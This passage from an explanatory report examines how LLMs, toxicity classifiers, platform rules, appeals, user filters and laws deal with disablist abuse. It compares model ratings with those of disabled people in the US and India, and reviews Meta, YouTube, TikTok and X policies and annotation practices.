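The classifiers' averages of 3.34 to 4.03 look dismal next to 7.07, but the numbers don't measure the same thing. Perspective's score reflects how many readers would object to a comment, whereas the raters judged how toxic it was. If few readers object to the remark about autism, Perspective should give it a low score, even if an autistic rater quite reasonably gives it a 10. (Microsoft's service returns levels of severity, so this objection applies less to it.)

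Comparing the order of the comments avoids this problem. A rank correlation is 1 if two raters put the comments in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. OpenAI's moderation service had a rank correlation of 0.57 with disabled people's toxicity ratings, and Microsoft's had 0.56. The four LLMs scored lower, from 0.51 for Gemini down to 0.36 for GPT-4, and Perspective also scored 0.36. The paper doesn't specify whether the classifiers' figures include the 25 harmless comments. Including them would make a high correlation easier to reach, so I wouldn't conclude that the classifiers were better than the LLMs, but their low averages don't show that they were worse either.

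The classifiers also had less information. They received only the comment, while the survey respondents and the LLMs were told that a disabled person was reading it on social media. One comment, "It's survival of the fittest", is hard to recognise as abuse without that information.

The study gave the human raters short definitions of toxicity and ableism but didn't give them to the LLMs, which made the task harder for the models. Phutane and colleagues did this deliberately, to measure how the models would do without help. That is reasonable, but a platform would normally give the model its policy. Claude's and Gemini's average ableism ratings were almost three points apart, and some of that disagreement may come from the models applying different definitions of "ableist".

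The study also can't show how often LLMs flag harmless posts about disability. It had only 25 harmless comments, and some of them, such as "Reddit is so toxic sometimes!", had nothing to do with disability. The post about the m-word shows that LLMs can make this error, but a useful estimate of how often they do would need hundreds of similar posts.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The text gives the classifiers' average toxicity score for disablist comments as 2.46, but the three averages in the table work out to 3.59. For Perspective, the text gives an average of 2.60 and the table 3.34. The two Perspective figures would match if the text used a scale from 0 to 10 and the table a scale from 1 to 10, but the same conversion raises 2.46 only to 3.21, not 3.59. All these averages are far below the disabled raters' 7.07, so the error doesn't affect the main result. The table's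 figures are safer to quote.

### Newer models and raters in India

The finding that LLMs underestimate the harm did not hold in a later study. *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) gave eight LLMs 100 of the same comments, 85 of them disablist. Four of the models came from American companies: GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (2024), and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). The other four were built for Hindi as well as English: Airavata, Gajendra and Nanda (2024), and Krutrim 2 (2025). The human raters were 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, and the scale this time ran from 0 to 10.

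| Rater | Ableism, disablist comments | Ableism, harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people, US | 6.47 | 1.12 |
| Disabled people, India | 6.97 | 2.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 8.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.32 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.61 | 0.70 |
| Nanda | 7.04 | 2.29 |
| Gajendra | 6.98 | 3.91 |
| Krutrim 2 | 6.37 | 0.13 |
| Airavata | 4.01 | 1.18 |

All four American models now rated the disablist comments as both more ableist and more toxic than disabled Americans did. Gemini's ableism rating changed the most, rising from 5.0 in the earlier study (converted to the new scale) to 9.3. Llama 3.1, the only release in both studies, rose only from 7.0 to 7.6, so the new selection of comments probably explains little of Gemini's rise. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama rated the harmless comments below 1 on average, which suggests the newer models didn't simply rate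 everything higher, though there were only 15 harmless comments.

On average, disabled people in India rated the disablist comments slightly higher for ableism than disabled Americans did, but the two groups disagreed about which comments were ableist. Americans gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28, and some called it ignorant or passive-aggressive. Indian raters gave it 1.63 and tended to see it as encouragement. Americans gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" only 0.67 because it was rude but could apply to anyone. Indian raters gave it 8.13, and one explained that such comments make disabled people wonder whether a partner stays out of pity.

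The rank correlation between the two groups' toxicity ratings was 0.51, the same as between Gemini's ratings and those of disabled Americans in the first study. The match is partly luck, because the two figures come from different sets of comments, but it suggests that one group of disabled people may predict another's ratings no better than an LLM does. Even people with similar backgrounds can disagree about pity. When *DisaBench* asked pairs of raters with experience of disability whether chatbot answers were harmful, they agreed on answers about pity barely more often than expected by chance.

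Where disabled Indians and disabled Americans disagreed, the American models' ratings were usually closer to the Americans'. One comment called attending a disability charity event "very motivating". Disabled Indians rated it 2.8, disabled Americans 5.78 and the American models an average of 6.18. Claude and GPT-4o labelled it "inspiration porn", a term from Western disability activism. Most models' ratings didn't change significantly when the instruction said the reader was in India. There were only 45 Indian raters, so most differences on single comments are uncertain, but the Indian rating of the charity comment was far below the other two.

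Phutane and Vashistha also had native speakers translate the comments into formal and casual Hindi. Indian raters gave similar ableism scores in both languages, but GPT-4o and Gemini gave much lower scores in Hindi. Claude and Llama also rated the formal Hindi as less ableist than the English. The paper's abstract says that all eight models were more tolerant in Hindi, but its tests found no significant difference for Nanda.

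Translation may explain part of the gap. The American models rated "What is wrong with you?" 8.32 for toxicity in English and 3.17 in Hindi, but the Hindi version, "Aapki pareshaani kya hai?", is closer to the kinder question "What's troubling you?" Translation is less likely to explain the drop in scores for a compliment on a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see". GPT-4o rated it 7.67 for ableism in English and 2.67 in formal Hindi, and Llama's score fell from 6.00 to 1.33.

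### "Aspie" and other words about autism

A model can also do well on average and still misjudge how a particular community talks. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) gave four LLMs 2,121 sentences from Reddit, with the surrounding text, and asked whether each sentence was ableist towards autistic people. The models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B (2023), and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B (2024). The researchers compared the models' answers with labels that autistic people had helped to check.

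The models often flagged sentences with words like "aspie" and "autie", even when autistic people used them to describe themselves. "Aspie" comes from Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis that many doctors no longer use, and some autistic people dislike the word. The models also flagged almost every sentence that contained a slur, even when the writer quoted someone else and disagreed. But they passed sentences that described autism as an illness or a deficit if the wording was clinical.

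Rizvi and colleagues tried to correct this by showing the models 58 examples in which people had labelled such descriptions as anti-autistic. The models still didn't flag similar sentences. Telling a model to answer as someone with many autistic traits, or as someone very accepting of autistic people, didn't help much either.

The researchers conclude that the models mostly reacted to keywords. The pattern of errors fits this, but the models' explanations are weaker evidence because they had to be under five words long, and an explanation that short will probably name a keyword. The paper also doesn't give a simple rate for either kind of error, so it is hard to say how often "aspie" led a model to a wrong judgement.

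People can also reasonably disagree about the clinical language. Doctors routinely describe autism in terms of deficits, and a parent who repeats a diagnosis may mean no harm, but many autistic people find the description demeaning. If a platform wants its model to flag this description, it will have to say so in its policy, and these results suggest that small models may not follow even a policy with examples. All four models were small enough to run on a good laptop, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that a company like Meta can afford.

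A follow-up, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), included ten models, among them OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B (2025), which was designed for moderation. It reports that two autistic annotators systematically reversed the models' labels. However, this comparison used only sentences on which the two annotators had at first disagreed, and they settled on a label after a discussion that the models did not have. Some reversals would be likely on sentences that hard, however good the model.

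### Tests published in 2026

No published study seems to have compared a model released in 2026 with disabled raters on disablist comments. The most recent evidence comes from standard hate speech tests, in which the correct answers are fixed in advance.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences from 2021, and focused on 421 sentence templates that are identical for seven groups, including disabled people, except for the group's name. Any difference in results between the groups must therefore come from the name. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones) was between 95% and 97%.

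None of the four models missed hate against disabled people significantly more often than the same hate against other groups. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. When Hy4 did not flag a sentence about women, its output often described the sentence as an expression of personal dislike, although it had classified the same words as hateful when they were about trans people.

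Wang and Song also tried adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instruction. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. Giving the LLMs in Phutane and colleagues' study the definitions might therefore not have brought their judgments much closer to those of disabled people, although definitions could matter more for a less familiar word like "ableist".

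These are good results for disabled people, but HateCheck doesn't test implicit hate. It has also been public for five years, so its sentences may be in the models' training data.

Implicit hate is still much harder to detect. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) on 600 texts from ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly implicit. With ordinary instructions, including some with examples or step-by-step reasoning, the model caught only 42% to 59% of the hateful texts. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective had caught 25% in a different ToxiGen sample.

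Gajewska and colleagues raised the figure to 75% by giving the model advice when its judgement was uncertain. The advice came from another copy of Gemini, drawing on Wikipedia articles about the group in question. The system flagged hardly any more harmless texts as a result. The six groups tested didn't include disabled people, so it is unknown whether the method would work for them. It might help with eugenic remarks, whose history Wikipedia covers well. It would probably help less with demeaning praise, where the advice would need to reflect how the praise feels to the person receiving it.

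A newer model can also catch more implicit hate but raise more false alarms. In *ParsHate* (2026), a test on Persian posts, implicit hate made up 22% of the hateful posts that GPT-5 (2025) missed, compared with 31% for a version of Llama 3 (2024) that the researchers had trained for the task. But GPT-5 also flagged more harmless metaphors as hate. Models could make similar mistakes with posts about disability, since disabled people often write about their lives with sarcasm and dark humour.

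### Cold explanations, and why some people preferred them

A platform could show an LLM's reasons to the person who wrote the comment. Phutane and colleagues asked another 40 disabled people to review 100 of the LLMs' explanations for 25 comments. Some reviewers suggested improvements to a single explanation, and others chose the better of two. The reviewers had no clear favourite among the four models and had many complaints about the explanations.

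The most common complaint was that the explanations were vague. For example, one comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude explained that this showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of disability", but the same explanation would fit nearly any comment in the collection. A disabled participant pointed out that many legally blind people still have some sight, which corrects the mistake and might teach the commenter something.

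Some explanations were wrong. In the later study, Krutrim's explanation for "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" was that the comment suggests disabled people can't feel genuine emotions, when it actually accuses someone of faking. A model that judges a comment correctly but for the wrong reason may well fail on a differently worded accusation of faking.

Reviewers also found the explanations cold and judgemental. Gemini labelled "I pray that God takes away your wheelchair forever!" an "extremely malicious statement", but a disabled participant thought the writer might just not realise that some people need a wheelchair permanently. Reviewers didn't want explanations that excused the comments, though, and several disliked how often Llama's started with phrases like "not ableist, but potentially condescending".

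The researchers' instruction probably contributed to the tone. They asked the models to explain ableism to someone unfamiliar with it, but also said the models could be as "candid, blunt, and elaborate" as they liked. GPT-4's explanations were blunt and averaged 12 words, compared with 35 for those that disabled people wrote. The same models might have written warmer and more specific explanations if given a different instruction.

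A later study appears to contradict these complaints. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o (2024) write seven short stories about disabled people at work or doing a task. One presents a blind woman making coffee as proof of her independence. The researchers checked that disabled readers found the stories ableist. They then asked 110 disabled people to mark the ableist phrases, explain the problem and rewrite the sentences, and combined the answers into one set of notes for each story. GPT-4o produced a second set by itself.

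More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that AI had written both. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with the two sets about equally, with average agreement of 72.3%. But when asked which set they preferred, 43.9% chose GPT-4o's notes, 23.4% chose the human ones and 32.7% had no preference. Those who liked GPT-4o's notes found them clear, concise and consistent. They found the human notes more moving and closer to real experience, but also wordy, with corrections that didn't always match the explanations.

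The results differ partly because the participants made different comparisons. Phutane and colleagues' reviewers compared AI explanations with each other or with what they would have liked to read, and never had to choose between an AI explanation and a human one. The researchers also asked them for improvements, which invites criticism. Smith and colleagues' participants compared GPT-4o with a real alternative that had its own faults.

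The researchers and GPT-4o also shaped the human notes. Smith and colleagues told participants to sound objective, "like a spell checker would", and to leave out personal stories. This removed much of what Phutane and colleagues' reviewers had found lacking in the AI explanations, such as warmth and personal experience. GPT-4o then drafted a summary of the participants' answers, which the researchers edited by hand, keeping the original wording where they could and including conflicting views. These choices probably made the notes seem wordy and inconsistent. GPT-4o had an advantage, because the researchers tried several instructions and rejected those that made its output inconsistent or too critical.

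The kind of text also matters. GPT-4o's notes used cautious phrases like "may reinforce stereotypes", which suit a writer who has made a well-meant mistake in a story but can sound like an excuse when the text is an insult to a disabled person. Even in this study, some participants found GPT-4o's tone sterile or complained that its corrections removed a character's deafness from the story.

The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because disabled people may prefer an LLM's explanation to a badly edited human one and still find it cold. The complaints from Phutane and colleagues' reviewers are more relevant to moderation because they concerned real comments. However, all of Smith and colleagues' participants had a degree and some training in disability or diversity, and none of the reviewers in either study had written the text under review. Neither study therefore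 tested explanations on the people who most need to understand them, such as someone who has just called a disabled person brave for buying groceries.

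## What happens when disabled people report abuse or post about disability?

When someone reports a comment on Instagram, the outcome depends on whether Meta's rules forbid the comment, whether its moderators or software apply those rules correctly, and, if they don't, whether an appeal corrects the mistake. Platforms publish long rules but very little about how well they apply them to any particular group.

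### The rules on paper

The main platforms all name disability as a protected characteristic, alongside race and religion. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and YouTube's *Hate speech policy* covers videos and comments. TikTok included disability and serious disease in the definition of hate speech it gave California's attorney general, and X forbids attacks based on either. In *Twitter To Remove Hate Content That Notes Disability, Disease*, O'Malley (2020) wrote that Twitter, now X, would start removing hateful tweets about disability when someone reported them.

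The rules differ more in their details. The table also draws on X's *Abuse and Harassment* and on the rules from TikTok (2024), which took effect that May and which TikTok has since replaced.

| Platform | What the rules forbid | A detail that matters to disabled users |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | slurs, dehumanising comparisons, wishes of death, calls for exclusion, insults about intelligence or worth | people may quote a slur to condemn it, or use it about themselves, if their intention is clear |
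| YouTube | slurs and stereotypes that incite hatred, claims that a group is physically or mentally inferior | an educational video may include hate speech, but the context must be in the video itself, not just the title |
| TikTok (2024 text) | "explicit or implicit" attacks on a protected group | harassing someone in retaliation also breaks the rules |
| X | attacks based on disability or serious disease | the harassment rule is about "malicious, unreciprocated targeting" |

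Neogi's argument that platforms often fail to recognise ableism as hate speech has some merit for implicit disablism, although the written rules do cover slurs and threats. Meta forbids insults about "dishonesty" aimed at people because of their disability, but someone who writes "Funny how you can walk when you want to" is denying that the target is disabled, so the rule may not apply. Neither Meta's rule nor YouTube's mentions pity, demeaning praise or accusations of faking. YouTube's separate harassment rule, in its 2024 wording, covered "prolonged insults or slurs" based on disability, so a single snide remark might not have qualified.

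### What changed in 2025

In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rule and renamed it "hateful conduct". Disability remained a protected characteristic, but Meta deleted several lines that had protected disabled people and other protected groups. The old text, which Meta still displays with the changes marked, banned statements that a protected group "shouldn't exist", a common theme of eugenic abuse. It also banned saying "I hate" or "I despise" about a group, and calling its members "freaks" or "abnormal". None of these examples appears in the new text.

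Meta's old policy text listed the r-word among insults about mental health. The new text bans allegations about "intellectual capacity" and mental illness but lists no words. Meta also cut a sentence explaining that a slur intimidates a group even when its immediate target isn't a member. Most people who call a referee the r-word know that he isn't disabled, so that sentence was relevant to how moderators should treat the word. Its removal doesn't prove that Meta now allows such insults, since the general ban on slurs remains and moderators also follow internal guidance.

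In a new exception, Meta explicitly allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. Users can therefore call a gay man mentally ill because he is gay, but the exception doesn't cover the same insult based on blindness. It mainly exposes LGBTQ people to abuse, but the insult also relies on contempt for mental illness.

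YouTube made a similar change more quietly. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules* (2025), YouTube's policy no longer mentions "gender identity and expression". YouTube also removed an example of hate speech that called a group's status a mental illness in need of a cure. The current rule still bans claims that a protected group is "diseased" or mentally deficient, so the example may still break it.

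Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the changes as a way to reduce wrongful removals. The Blaze quotes his argument that if filters "accidentally censor just 1% of posts, that's millions of people". Disabled people whose posts about their own lives trip a filter would benefit from fewer such mistakes. But even a small rate of missed abuse also affects many people, and Meta announced that it would wait for someone to report less serious violations before acting, which leaves more of the reporting to the people under attack.

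### Two reports that failed

The Oversight Board has published two cases in which Meta left up abuse of disabled people after a user complained. In the first, a commenter on a Facebook advertisement for *Love on the Spectrum*, a Netflix dating show about autistic people, called people on the spectrum "a different species of human" and mocked a girl by name. Meta kept the comment up until the Board asked about it. The Oversight Board's *Comment Targeting People with Down Syndrome* calls it a "particularly blatant example" and describes a serious problem with enforcement. Both the Board and Meta describe the comment as an attack on people with Down's syndrome, although the words they quote refer to "the spectrum", which usually means autism. In *Comment targeting people with Down Syndrome* (2025), Meta accepts that the comment broke its rules on hateful conduct and on bullying.

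In the second, subtler case, from September 2025, a couple, one of whom uses a wheelchair, appeared in an affectionate Instagram video about the advantages of dating a wheelchair user. A stranger replied, "And she never run away", with a saluting emoji. The comment looks harmless without the video, but the person who complained read it as an allusion to rape. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment Targeting Wheelchair User*, Meta again left the comment up, then removed it after deciding that it implicitly mocked someone's medical condition.

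These cases show that both blatant and implicit abuse can stay up after someone reports it. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because the Board publishes this kind of short decision only when Meta has admitted a mistake.

The wheelchair case also exposed a problem with Meta's reporting rules, under which some kinds of bullying count as violations only if the target reports them personally. The Board wants users to be able to name trusted accounts that could report for them, which might help someone too ill or distressed to read through the abuse herself. Meta replied that this would be technically difficult and open to misuse, but agreed to explore it.

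Accuracy figures could show whether such failures are common. In September 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurately people and software enforce the hate speech rule. Meta agreed only to give the Board global accuracy data in confidence, and the Board was still waiting for that data when it decided the first case in April 2025.

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) has a similar gap for a different reason. California required platforms to report on how they handle categories such as hate speech, but X sued, and the courts held that this part of the law violated free speech. TikTok therefore omits the figures. Even complete figures would be sorted by the rule broken, not the group attacked, so they wouldn't show how well TikTok protects disabled people.

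### Blind TikTok users who answered back

Neogi cites a 2024 study of 20 blind and low-vision TikTok users, which gives the most detailed account of moderation from the perspective of users whose content is moderated. The researchers spent a year interviewing 60 visually impaired people they had found on the app, and 20 described having content removed or restricted. That one-third share can't be generalized to all blind users, because the researchers added questions about moderation only after several interviewees had raised it, and they recruited active users who were open about their sight.

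Fifteen of the 20 interviewees described moderation that they linked to prejudice or conflict with other users. Strangers asked mocking questions, such as how a blind person knows when she is clean after using the toilet. Some interviewees replied harshly, and TikTok removed their videos or banned them while the strangers' comments stayed up. TikTok flagged one woman's video for bullying someone who had harassed her about her disability. She appealed, but TikTok told her the video was still wrong and didn't restore it.

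A troll can word a question carefully, wait for an angry answer and report it, a tactic the researchers call entrapment. A classifier would make this easier, since it would usually score an insult higher than a polite but humiliating question. The study relies on the interviewees' accounts. One interviewee didn't say exactly what was in a deleted video, and the researchers inferred from its removal that it contained harsh language.

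TikTok may also have applied its rules correctly. The 2024 text forbids "retaliatory harassment", so an insulting reply breaks the rules even if the other person started it. In those cases, the error would be leaving up the original question. X instead forbids "unreciprocated" targeting, which seems to give people more room to answer back. But that wording could also hurt disabled users, because a troll could argue that the abuse is no longer unreciprocated once the target has replied.

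Twelve interviewees described removals that they blamed on the software. One interviewee said that, because of a visual impairment, their face was often at the top of the screen instead of in the middle. When they wore a strapless dress, TikTok flagged the videos as showing an underage naked person. Neogi mentions a similar case, in which a platform banned a woman with dwarfism from livestreaming because it mistook her for a child. TikTok reports that it reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations, "such as nudity or youth safety". Software trained mostly on non-disabled people may misclassify videos in those same categories because of a disabled person's body or way of filming.

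Another interviewee quoted her abusive father in a video about her childhood, and TikTok removed it for hate speech within a split second. She posted the same video without captions, and it stayed up. This is only one case, but it is unusually good evidence that the captions triggered the removal, because she changed nothing else. Without them, the video was no longer accessible to deaf viewers, including a friend of hers, who had to rely on her messages to find out what was in it.

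Appealing was also harder for blind users, who had to find small icons, follow a chain of links and listen to long guidelines through a screen reader. Fifteen of the 20 contacted TikTok, and although a few got their videos back, many received only an automatic reply or none. One woman accidentally "liked" her harassers' videos while looking for the block button, and deleting a rude comment during a livestream could make the screen reader read it aloud. Some interviewees stopped replying to abuse, and one made her videos as neutral as possible so that nobody would report them.

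### What TikTok admitted, and what users suspect

Platforms usually cite a rule when they remove a post, but they give no explanation when views fall, so users have to guess the reason. Many suspect shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly shows an account's posts to fewer people. One blind woman noticed that her videos did well when she only talked but badly when she danced, and concluded that TikTok didn't want to show people a blind woman. She may be right, but a ranking system that follows viewers' behaviour would produce the same pattern if viewers preferred her talking to her dancing.

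Users have good reason to be suspicious, because TikTok has deliberately hidden disabled people before. In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked instructions that told moderators to mark users who seemed vulnerable to bullying, including people with autism, Down's syndrome or facial disfigurement. TikTok then limited how widely their videos spread, in some cases by showing them only in the user's own country. The company confirmed the policy, calling it a temporary response to bullying and the wrong approach. Techdirt's *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2019) accepts that the intentions were good but calls the execution "atrocious". It treats the affair as a warning to anyone who demands that platforms stop all bad behaviour, since hiding the likely victims is an easy way to reduce bullying.

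The 2019 case involved a leaked written policy that people carried out. No comparable document supports the newer claims. In November 2026, KQED's *Sickfluencers, the Covid-Conscious Lesbian Bar and the Algorithmic Ableism Trap* featured Jess Rauchberg, a researcher and disabled creator who uses "algorithmic ableism" for the way platforms suppress disabled creators while amplifying ridicule of them. Rauchberg draws partly on personal experience, which can't distinguish a platform's choices from its audience's.

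The claims that platforms amplify ridicule of disabled people and suppress their posts need different evidence. A ranking system that rewards strong reactions could easily amplify ridicule without any rule about disability, because mockery attracts both laughter and outrage. To show suppression, researchers would need to compare the reach of similar posts by disabled and non-disabled people, ideally using the platform's data on how often it showed each post and why. Until then, it is reasonable to suspect that today's algorithms suppress disabled people's posts, but this has not been established.

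### Filters that disabled people would choose

If platforms won't remove disablist comments, disabled users might still be able to filter them out. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is Not Bliss*, asked 23 disabled social media users in the United States, Canada and Europe how such a filter should work. All had disclosed their disability online, and fourteen were content creators. After short individual interviews, they discussed mock-ups in eight 90-minute focus groups of two or three people.

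The first mock-ups treated ableism as one category. Users could switch it off, choose what share of ableist posts to remove, or set how intense a comment had to be before the filter acted. The next set offered a separate control for each of the 11 types of abuse from the team's 2024 study. The last set showed ways to present a filtered comment: an AI paraphrase, a warning labeled with the type of ableism, or a warning labeled only "ableism".

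Most participants wanted to filter by type of comment, because people find different things hurtful. One man could block someone who used open hate speech, but patronising comments wore him down because he felt he had to educate the writer. A woman who posts nail tutorials could joke about patronising remarks, but sexual comments made her feel unsafe. An intensity scale would have suited neither of them, and one participant compared it to asking whether somebody had been "mildly" punched in the face. Participants also preferred on-off switches, which some said were easier to use with a screen reader or limited hand control.

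Filtering by type of abuse is nearly the opposite of giving each post a single toxicity score. It is also harder to do, since a filter for accusations of faking a disability works only if a model can recognise them, and existing systems often can't. Participants didn't expect the software to do this reliably. They worried that it would hide posts by friends who call themselves "cripples", or by people quoting abuse they have received. They wanted to exempt trusted accounts, see what the filter had hidden and undo its mistakes.

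Most participants preferred warnings to removal. A warning let them decide whether they felt up to reading the comment, and naming the type of comment reassured some of them that the AI had understood it. Others found even the label upsetting on a bad day. Many admitted they would click through out of curiosity, one of them about 80% of the time. Participants generally disliked the paraphrases because they seemed fake and patronising and didn't change what everyone else could read. Several creators needed to know what people were spreading about them, and some participants wanted to see threats for their own safety. Heung and colleagues therefore recommend notifying users of physical threats instead of hiding them.

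Warnings would also have to be accessible. Sharevski and Zeidieh interviewed 13 blind or low-vision people about TikTok's misinformation warnings and found that the warnings were inaccessible to them (*I Don’t Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth*).

The main objection to personal filters, raised by the participants themselves, was that a filter changes only one person's view, so the abuse stays up for her followers and other people can join in. One creator asked why ableism should be "an exception" when platforms delete other kinds of hate for everyone. Another participant said that unsafe communities need a "community responsibility". Disabled people also have to set up, check and correct the filters themselves. A creator who already used a word filter was "constantly updating" it with new versions of the same insults. Another had blocked the word "herbal" to stop offers of miracle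 cures, and then worried about losing comments on herbal tea.

Participants in the study responded to a mock-up, so the results show what they liked but not what would help them over several months of using a working filter. The researchers recruited from earlier participants and their contacts, many of whom were experienced advocates. People who have left social media because of abuse might well prefer to have everything removed.

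### Virtual reality and filters in plain words

Harassment in social virtual reality, where people meet as avatars, can involve bodies as well as words. Some disabled users give their avatar a wheelchair or a cane, and strangers may push the chair or grab the cane. In *Safety vs. Social Image*, Zhang, Killough and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 disabled people to design protections against such harassment. They built a virtual café and drew four rings around each participant's avatar, at 1.5, 4, 12 and 25 feet, based on a theory of how distance affects social behaviour. They then staged examples of harassment at each distance and discussed four responses: informing the user, educating the harasser, requiring consent for contact, and active defence.

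Participants used distance to judge whether an insult was meant for them and how serious it was. They also considered how much effort the harasser had made and how bystanders reacted. Some saw harassment as a chance to teach people about disability, while others wanted the platform to intervene. Some cared more about appearing sociable than about safety, and preferred to respond gently rather than confront the harasser. Automatic protection could therefore leave them feeling worse off. Meta's Personal Boundary, for example, keeps other avatars at a distance, including those of people with a friendly interest in a user's virtual wheelchair.

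The study was small, and only five participants had experienced disability-related harassment in social VR. Its simulated scenes may have felt less threatening than real harassment. But it supports the focus groups' finding that disabled people differ in which protections they want, and that the same person sometimes wants different ones in different situations.

One way to do this is to let people describe in their own words what they want to filter. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a system that turns such a description into instructions for an LLM. The user first writes what the filter should catch and labels a few comments on which the model's answers are inconsistent. When the filter later makes mistakes, the system groups them into patterns and suggests changes to the instructions, which the user can accept or edit. To make the results more consistent, the model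 judges each comment five times and the system uses the majority answer.

All 16 people in a laboratory test preferred this way of correcting a filter to a fully automatic method, although the two performed about equally well. Ten YouTube creators then used it to manage their comments for three weeks, and six kept using it or wanted to. Neither test focused on disability, but a disabled creator could tell such a tool to catch "comments that suggest I'm faking, but not questions about how my condition varies". A word filter can't make that distinction. Deleting the comments it catches would protect her viewers too. She would still have to do this work herself, although Wang and colleagues suggest that communities facing similar abuse could share their filters.

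### What the law requires

British law relies partly on the same idea. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms, once the regulator Ofcom has put them on a register, to offer adults tools that reduce how much of certain kinds of legal content they see or alert them to it. The tools must cover abuse that targets disability and content that incites hatred against disabled people. An earlier draft would have made platforms address legal but harmful content for adults more directly, but the government dropped this in 2022 after critics warned that companies would delete lawful speech as a precaution. The compromise protects free expression by leaving posts up, which is what the focus group participants disliked about filters.

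The Act is stricter about illegal content and the protection of children. Platforms must remove illegal posts, such as criminal threats, once they know about them, and must protect children from content that is abusive about disability, even if it is legal. The Act also made it an offence to send flashing images to someone with epilepsy in order to harm them. But most of the implicit disablism described in research is legal, so the Act's protection for adults is mostly limited to filters and the enforcement of each platform's own rules.

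The European Union's Digital Services Act doesn't define hate speech. Other EU and national laws determine what is illegal, and the EU's 2008 common criminal rules on hate speech cover race and religion but not disability. The Act's strength is its procedural rules. A platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must tell the author why and whether software was involved, so a secret shadowban on those grounds would be unlawful. Users can challenge both a removal and a decision to leave up something they reported, and except on small platforms, software alone can't decide the complaint. Rights like these might have helped the woman whose TikTok appeal was unsuccessful more than a better classifier would have.

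The largest platforms must also assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. They must break these indicators down by language but do not have to do so by the group affected, so a platform can comply fully without revealing whether its software makes more mistakes about disabled people.

India's Supreme Court considered a petition about stand-up comedians who had made derogatory remarks on YouTube about people with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic condition that weakens the muscles. According to Neogi, the Court treated the remarks as commercial speech that didn't deserve free-speech protection, and told the government to issue guidelines on online content to safeguard disabled people's dignity.

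Critics feared that the decision would make people avoid even lawful jokes and criticism. Neogi shares that concern but also doubts that guidelines would do much good. A regulator can act against a named comedian with a channel, but a meme that mocks stammering spreads through thousands of accounts whose owners may not think of it as hateful. The Court's reasoning could also harm the people it was meant to protect. If jokes lose protection because they earn money on YouTube, a disabled comedian who makes a living from jokes about her own condition loses that protection too.

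## Whose judgement should count as the right answer?

An error rate measures how often a classifier's decisions differ from labels that people chose, so it is only as reliable as those labels. A developer usually gives each comment to a few annotators, often three or five, and keeps the majority's answer. This works well when the annotators know roughly the same things, because the vote usually corrects one person's careless mistake. But the majority can also outvote an annotator who is right because they know something the others don't.

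Suppose five people label the invented comment "You can't be that ill if you post every day."

| Annotator | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | contains no insult | harmless |
| B | sounds like a friend teasing | harmless |
| C | seems a fair point | harmless |
| D | might be meant to cheer someone up | harmless |
| E, who has chronic fatigue syndrome | strangers write this to accuse people of faking | abusive |

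The vote is four to one, so the dataset records the comment as harmless and omits E's reason. A classifier tested on that dataset is scored as correct if it misses the comment and as producing a false positive if it flags it.

People like E will nearly always lose such votes. About one person in six has a significant disability, so if a developer picks five annotators at random, fewer than one panel in 25 will have a disabled majority. Autistic people make up about 1% of the population, so around 95 panels in 100 will include none. Since disabled people tend to rate disablist comments as more toxic than other people do, different panels would probably have labelled some comments differently.

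### Nine annotators and 2,400 sentences about autism

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024), in *AUTALIC*, tried to produce better labels for one disability, autism. Their dataset, also called AUTALIC, contains 2,400 sentences about it from 192 Reddit forums, along with neighbouring sentences for context. Nine undergraduates volunteered to label the 2,400 sentences. At least three described themselves as neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, ADHD and similar differences. Each team of three labelled 800 sentences as "ableist", "not ableist" or "needs more context".

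First, the annotators attended an orientation based on neurodiversity, the view that autism is a valid form of human variation and not a defect. It covered the links between early autism research and Nazi eugenics. They also learned to notice small changes in wording. For example, "I am not autistic" is a plain statement, but "At least I am not autistic" implies that being autistic is shameful. The annotators had a glossary of 34 terms and could change their earlier labels.

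The annotators still didn't agree much, with an average kappa of 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance. Most of the sentences weren't ableist, so even annotators who guessed would often have agreed. The published label counts imply that any two annotators agreed on roughly 82% of sentences, compared with 76% by chance.

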